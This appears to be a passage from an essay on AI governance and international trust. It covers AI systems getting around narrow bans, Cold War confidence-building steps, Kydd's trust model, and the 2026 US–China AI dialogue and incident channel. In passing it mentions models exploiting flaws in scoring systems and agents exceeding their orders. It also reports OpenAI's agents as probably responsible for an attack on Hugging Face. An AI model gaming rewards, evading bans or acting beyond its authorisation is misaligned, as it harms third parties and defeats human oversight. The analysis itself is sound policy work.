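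However, these are one company's results on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in a scoring system if training rewarded that, and exploiting such flaws is very similar to exploiting gaps in a ban. Later training might also weaken what a model has learned. In the mathematical model of Brennan and colleagues, an agent that has learned to obey a rule gradually unlearns it if later training rewards only task completion, though an agent with more experience of obeying unlearns it more slowly.

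Broad principles are also harder for a rival to check. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method for training models to behave in line with the rules they state. The improvement extended to principles left out of the training, which is further evidence that this kind of training generalizes. But the paper notes that judges may disagree about whether a model has followed a vague rule, such as being good and respectful, while they should mostly agree about a precise one. Anthropic's constitution, as quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), also lists ease of evaluation as an advantage of clear rules.

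A developer could teach its AI a broad principle of not harming a rival country, while a treaty prohibited specific acts that inspectors could test for. The rival would have good evidence about the prohibited acts, but would have to trust the developer about everything else the principle was supposed to cover.

### When a ban works without knowledge of the AI's goals

In the gas dispute, the rival does not need to know the AI's scores if every plan the ban allows would cause the rival only a tolerable loss. If the AI can do nothing except choose from a list of offers that both sides have approved, the rival can lose no more than it would under the worst offer on the list, whatever the AI's goals are. But if even one allowed plan would cause an intolerable loss, the rival has to estimate how highly the AI would score that plan, which depends on the AI's goals.

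Engineers may be able to rule out ways around a narrow prohibition if the AI has few actuators and a limited task. If a system controls only a single valve, they can check each of its options. They could not do this for a general-purpose agent with internet access and a budget. They would also have to repeat the check for each successor, because a more capable AI may find plans that its predecessor missed, even with the same actuators and access.

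A rival that cannot block every harmful workaround could rely on deterrence. It would need an upper limit on how much the AI could gain from a workaround and a good chance of tracing the damage to its source, but it would not need to know exactly what the AI is trying to achieve. Both conditions are plausible in a dispute over a gas field, but much less so in a race for a decisive strategic advantage, because the winner might be able to prevent any punishment.

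The remaining possibility is that the AI holds the ban as a principle and applies it to routes nobody listed. As with a law-following agent, the rival would have to know that this principle outweighs the AI's other goals, and nobody can yet verify that with confidence. Even with full access to their own company's models, Kutasov and colleagues could not rule out situations where Claude would take harmful action on its own.

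## From small commitments to larger ones: Cold War steps and the 2026 United States–China AI dialogue

A government that cannot tell whether a rival's AI will respect a ban may have to judge whether it can trust the rival government instead. The two governments can start with promises that risk little and move on to harder ones if both keep them. Diplomats call the early steps confidence-building measures. They include hotlines and notice of military exercises, and are meant to lower suspicion before larger agreements. The United States and China began trying this approach for AI in 2026.

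### Osgood's small steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to wind down the arms race without starting from a treaty. One country announces a series of small conciliatory steps, carries them out on schedule and invites its rival to respond in kind. It continues for a while even if the rival does nothing. Each step must be visible to the rival and small enough that the country can still defend itself. The country takes bigger steps if the rival reciprocates, and pushes back just enough to restore its position if the rival takes advantage.

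President John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet Union published his speech and stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. The two governments agreed on a hotline ten days after the speech and signed a partial test ban in August.

But the two leaders had nearly fought a nuclear war over Cuba eight months before the speech, so they already had a strong reason to want these things. The goodwill also didn't stop the arms race. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more than a thousand long-range missiles.

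### Which promises reveal anything

Osgood's plan works poorly against a hostile rival that reciprocates small steps only to make the other side careless. The political scientist Andrew Kydd addressed this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it. In his model, a concession reassures the other side only if an untrustworthy state would be unlikely to make it.

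Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is trustworthy. B makes a promise that trustworthy states always keep and untrustworthy states keep 60% of the time. If B keeps it, A's confidence rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%, or about 63%.

That is well short of the 86% that A needed in the first trust dilemma. More kept promises would help, but how much depends on how tempting they are to break:

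| How often an untrustworthy state keeps each promise | A's confidence after one kept promise | After four | Kept promises needed to reach 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 63% | 89% | 4 |
| 10% | 91% | 99.99% | 1 |

One hard promise is therefore worth more than thirty easy ones. The table also overstates the value of the easy promises, because it is calculated as if an untrustworthy state decides separately whether to keep each one. If B keeps them all for the same reason, such as wanting to look respectable, the second kept promise adds almost no evidence to the first.

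To show that a state is peaceful, a promise must require a larger sacrifice from an aggressive state than from a peaceful one. Patell and Guest's model showed that when both would lose the same amount, the aggressive state may be more willing to make the promise, because it has more to gain from looking peaceful. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a peaceful state and 25 to one planning an invasion. Both would pay 8 in cash to be trusted. If they instead had to scrap their army's river-crossing equipment, the peaceful state might lose 2 and the invader 30, so only the peaceful state would do it.

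A concession can also be too large to be useful, because a trustworthy state that fears its rival will refuse one that would leave it defenseless. Useful concessions are therefore more than trivial but small enough that the state can still defend itself.

If trustworthy states always keep a promise, one breach proves that B is untrustworthy. But if they break it by mistake 5% of the time, a breach lowers A's confidence in B from 50% to 11%, while a kept promise raises it only to 61%. An honest government whose AI agents sometimes exceed their orders could therefore lose trust much faster than it gains it, unless it can explain what happened.

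### From Helsinki to START

The Cold War offers a sequence that seems to fit the theory:

| Year | Step | What other states could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Helsinki Final Act: 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops | Little beyond what satellites and spies could see, since inviting observers was voluntary |
| 1986 | Stockholm Document: 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Inspectors could arrive within 36 hours of a request, which the host could not refuse |
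| 1987 | INF Treaty: no ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | Inspectors visited declared sites and watched the factory gates |
| 1991 | START: limits on long-range weapons | Inspections, notifications and shared missile-test data |

The Helsinki measures were deliberately weak. They were voluntary, and on Soviet territory they applied only within 250 kilometers of the border. Even an untrustworthy state could easily comply with them, but the Soviet Union did not fully comply in 1981. It announced a large exercise, Zapad-81, during the political crisis in neighboring Poland, but did not disclose the number of troops, which was about 100,000.

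Compliance with the Stockholm measures was harder to fake. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, but a government planning a surprise attack could not know which of its exercises the inspectors would choose. American inspectors made their first visit to the Soviet Union under these measures in August 1987, less than four months before the two countries signed the INF Treaty.

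### Did the small steps cause the large ones?

The order of events fits the theory better than their timing does. The Helsinki measures led to nothing much bigger for ten years. During that time the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, invaded Afghanistan and, in 1983, walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. Progress sped up after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He wanted to rescue a failing economy and cut military spending. In August 1986 he sent the chief of the Soviet general staff to Stockholm to accept inspections that Soviet negotiators had resisted for years.

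Gorbachev was a new leader with new interests, which probably explains most of the shift, including its timing. Notices about military exercises are unlikely to have changed his mind about the Soviet economy, but the earlier steps probably made the shift easier to carry out. Diplomats from 35 countries already had a forum and a common vocabulary for military notifications, and admitting foreign inspectors to a missile base was a smaller step once Soviet officers had admitted them to an exercise.

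Kydd's theory explains the larger concessions better. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles under the INF Treaty as the United States. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions and assault-crossing units from Eastern Europe. A Soviet leader planning to invade the West would have needed those forces, so Western governments that had doubted Gorbachev's speeches had much less reason to doubt these cuts.

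By 1991 trust was high enough for something close to Osgood's scheme to work. President George H. W. Bush announced in September that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. These parallel steps came at the end of the process, after earlier concessions had made them believable, which limits their value as a model for AI.

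### Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments are at a much earlier stage. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would start talking about AI and set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. He added that such talks were possible "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

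The first session took place in September, alongside trade talks in New York and Washington. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After the session, Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though each government published a list of what the two had agreed.

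War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) and World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* quote both governments' documents. With later statements by officials, they give this picture:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence," next by November | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, next in November | What either side must do as a result |
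| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "super intelligence" incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents | What counts as an incident, and how soon to report it |
| Human control | No major military action without a human involved | AI must stay under human control | Which actions are "major," and what the human must do |
| Testing | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices | State media want shared definitions of serious risk | Whether either side would see the other's test results |

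Describing the testing exchange on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would help an honest developer find faults in its models, but developers could share their methods without disclosing their test results.

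The row on human control has weaker evidence than the others. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in a television interview on November 20, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The 2024 Lima sentence did appear in both governments' written accounts.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for November 27. On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen summit, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin article still listed the next session as due that month, so the summit apparently did not count as that session. If the session was held, the two governments kept a promise to meet, but a government planning to cheat would have kept it too.

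### What would trigger a warning?

The incident channel is the most concrete item on the list. Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when one of its models is involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would run the channel or how the two sides would respond to a warning.

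Chinese officials seem to know that this is a problem. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries an article by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, which sets out an agenda for November based partly on conversations with people involved in the Chinese negotiations. The article calls for the two sides to agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The last item would bring reporting closer to an obligation. The United States had not published its own agenda when World Journal compared the two positions.

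The attack on Hugging Face shows why the details of a notice rule matter. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible only a week after the attack ended. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of an incident would have been impossible to obey, while one requiring it within 24 hours of discovery would have allowed a warning on July 21, eight days after the attack ended. Under either rule, OpenAI would first have had to tell the American government.

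The name could also matter. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and Beijing says it respects the American wording. But a government that wanted to keep quiet about a misbehaving agent could argue that the agent was not superintelligent, and most experts would agree.

An even bigger difficulty is that neither side could easily tell whether the other was keeping the promise. An army of 100,000 on maneuvers is visible from space, so other governments knew when the Soviet Union had given an incomplete notice. But people outside a company may have no way to see an AI incident inside its network. If China sends no warnings for a year, it may have had no incidents, or it may have hidden some. That silence should leave American confidence almost unchanged, because even an untrustworthy government would send no warnings in a year without incidents.

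A warning about an incident that the other side would never have discovered is much more informative, because it embarrasses the sender and may reveal a weakness. Suppose a trustworthy government would report such an incident 80% of the time and an untrustworthy one 10% of the time. One report would raise a 50% belief that the sender is trustworthy to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. A channel used for a few awkward admissions would therefore build more trust than one that went unused for years. It would also let an honest government explain an accident before its rival mistook it for an attack.

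### The case for modest steps

War on the Rocks describes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they have no verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power. It judges them by whether they could help each side understand the other better and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard they can be useful even if neither government becomes more trustworthy, because governments that expect to remain enemies still benefit from being able to tell each other that a runaway program was not an attack.

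Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. In a 2024 article for the Brookings Institution, Graham Webster and Ryan Hass urged negotiators to concentrate on subjects where progress was realistic. Starting small also gives officials something to show for their efforts. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, said picking something relatively easy can build mutual trust. He was recommending farm trade, though, and gave AI and chip controls as examples of contentious issues.

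The record of communication between the two militaries gives some reason for doubt. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* recounts that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore contact, but they used it little. A hotline that closes when relations worsen is unavailable when it is most needed, much like the New START inspections. Defense officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, to work on crisis communication again. An agreement that neither side may suspend the AI channel during a dispute would be a modest step, but more informative than another meeting.

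### What the skeptics fear

Skeptics can accept all of Kydd's theory and conclude from it that the dialogue reveals almost nothing about either government's intentions. A hostile government could attend a meeting at little expense, and it would lose nothing by agreeing that humans should control AI, since it wants to control its own AI anyway.

They also worry that kept promises could create false confidence. Suppose American officials believe an untrustworthy China would keep each small promise 60% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. After four kept promises, they would be 89% confident that China is trustworthy, enough to cooperate in the first trust dilemma. The evidence would justify only 55% confidence. At that level, cooperating has an average payoff of about −0.5, compared with about 1.65 for holding back. The officials would therefore cooperate when they should hold back, a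 mistake they would have avoided without the dialogue.

Vague promises make this more likely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. He supports the principle of human control but says officials still lack concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or escalates a war. Without such scenarios, it is hard to say what a promise of human control should forbid.

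A government might also use talks to buy time, keeping the easy promises while it catches up. This objection applies less to the 2026 dialogue than to a real limit on AI, because neither government has slowed down in exchange for the talks. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The talks could still delay domestic action if politicians pointed to them as proof that someone was handling the problem. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails even when he agreed to the alert system in September. Beijing has not treated the dialogue as a substitute for wider rules. Its foreign ministry insists in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

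### After one side pulls ahead

A government may keep its promises because it is trustworthy or because its rival can retaliate. While power is balanced, an observer can't tell which from the government's record. Suppose an untrustworthy government would gain 10 by breaking a promise but lose 15 from retaliation. It would keep the promise every time. An observer who began 50% sure that the government was trustworthy should still be 50% sure after it has kept the promise a hundred times, because a trustworthy government would have done the same. If AI then gives the untrustworthy government such a lead that it would lose only 2 from retaliation, it would come out 8 ahead by breaking the promise, and the observer could not have predicted the change from its record.

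This is the power shift problem again, and it limits the lessons of the Cold War sequence. Gorbachev made his most reassuring concessions while the Soviet Union was weakening, so they are poor evidence about what a country does while it pulls ahead.

The United States did pull ahead after 1991, and its treatment of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a closer parallel. The 1972 treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles. The United States stayed in it for 30 years, then withdrew in 2002, when Russia was far weaker. It gave the required six months' notice and cited the danger of missiles from other countries, so it broke no promise. But Russian planners who expected it to stay in the treaty because it had done so for 30 years would have been wrong.

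Leaders' personal commitments may not last either. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." A Chinese official could believe him and still worry about what happens after Trump's term ends in 2029.

Governments reveal more about themselves by keeping promises they could get away with breaking. If Bessent is right that the United States leads, Beijing can learn something from whether Washington reports embarrassing incidents now, and more from whether it still does so as its lead grows. This works only if the lead grows slowly enough for such incidents to occur along the way. If one side goes from near parity to dominance within a few months, its rival will have to judge it almost entirely by how it behaved when it still had reason to fear the consequences of breaking a promise.
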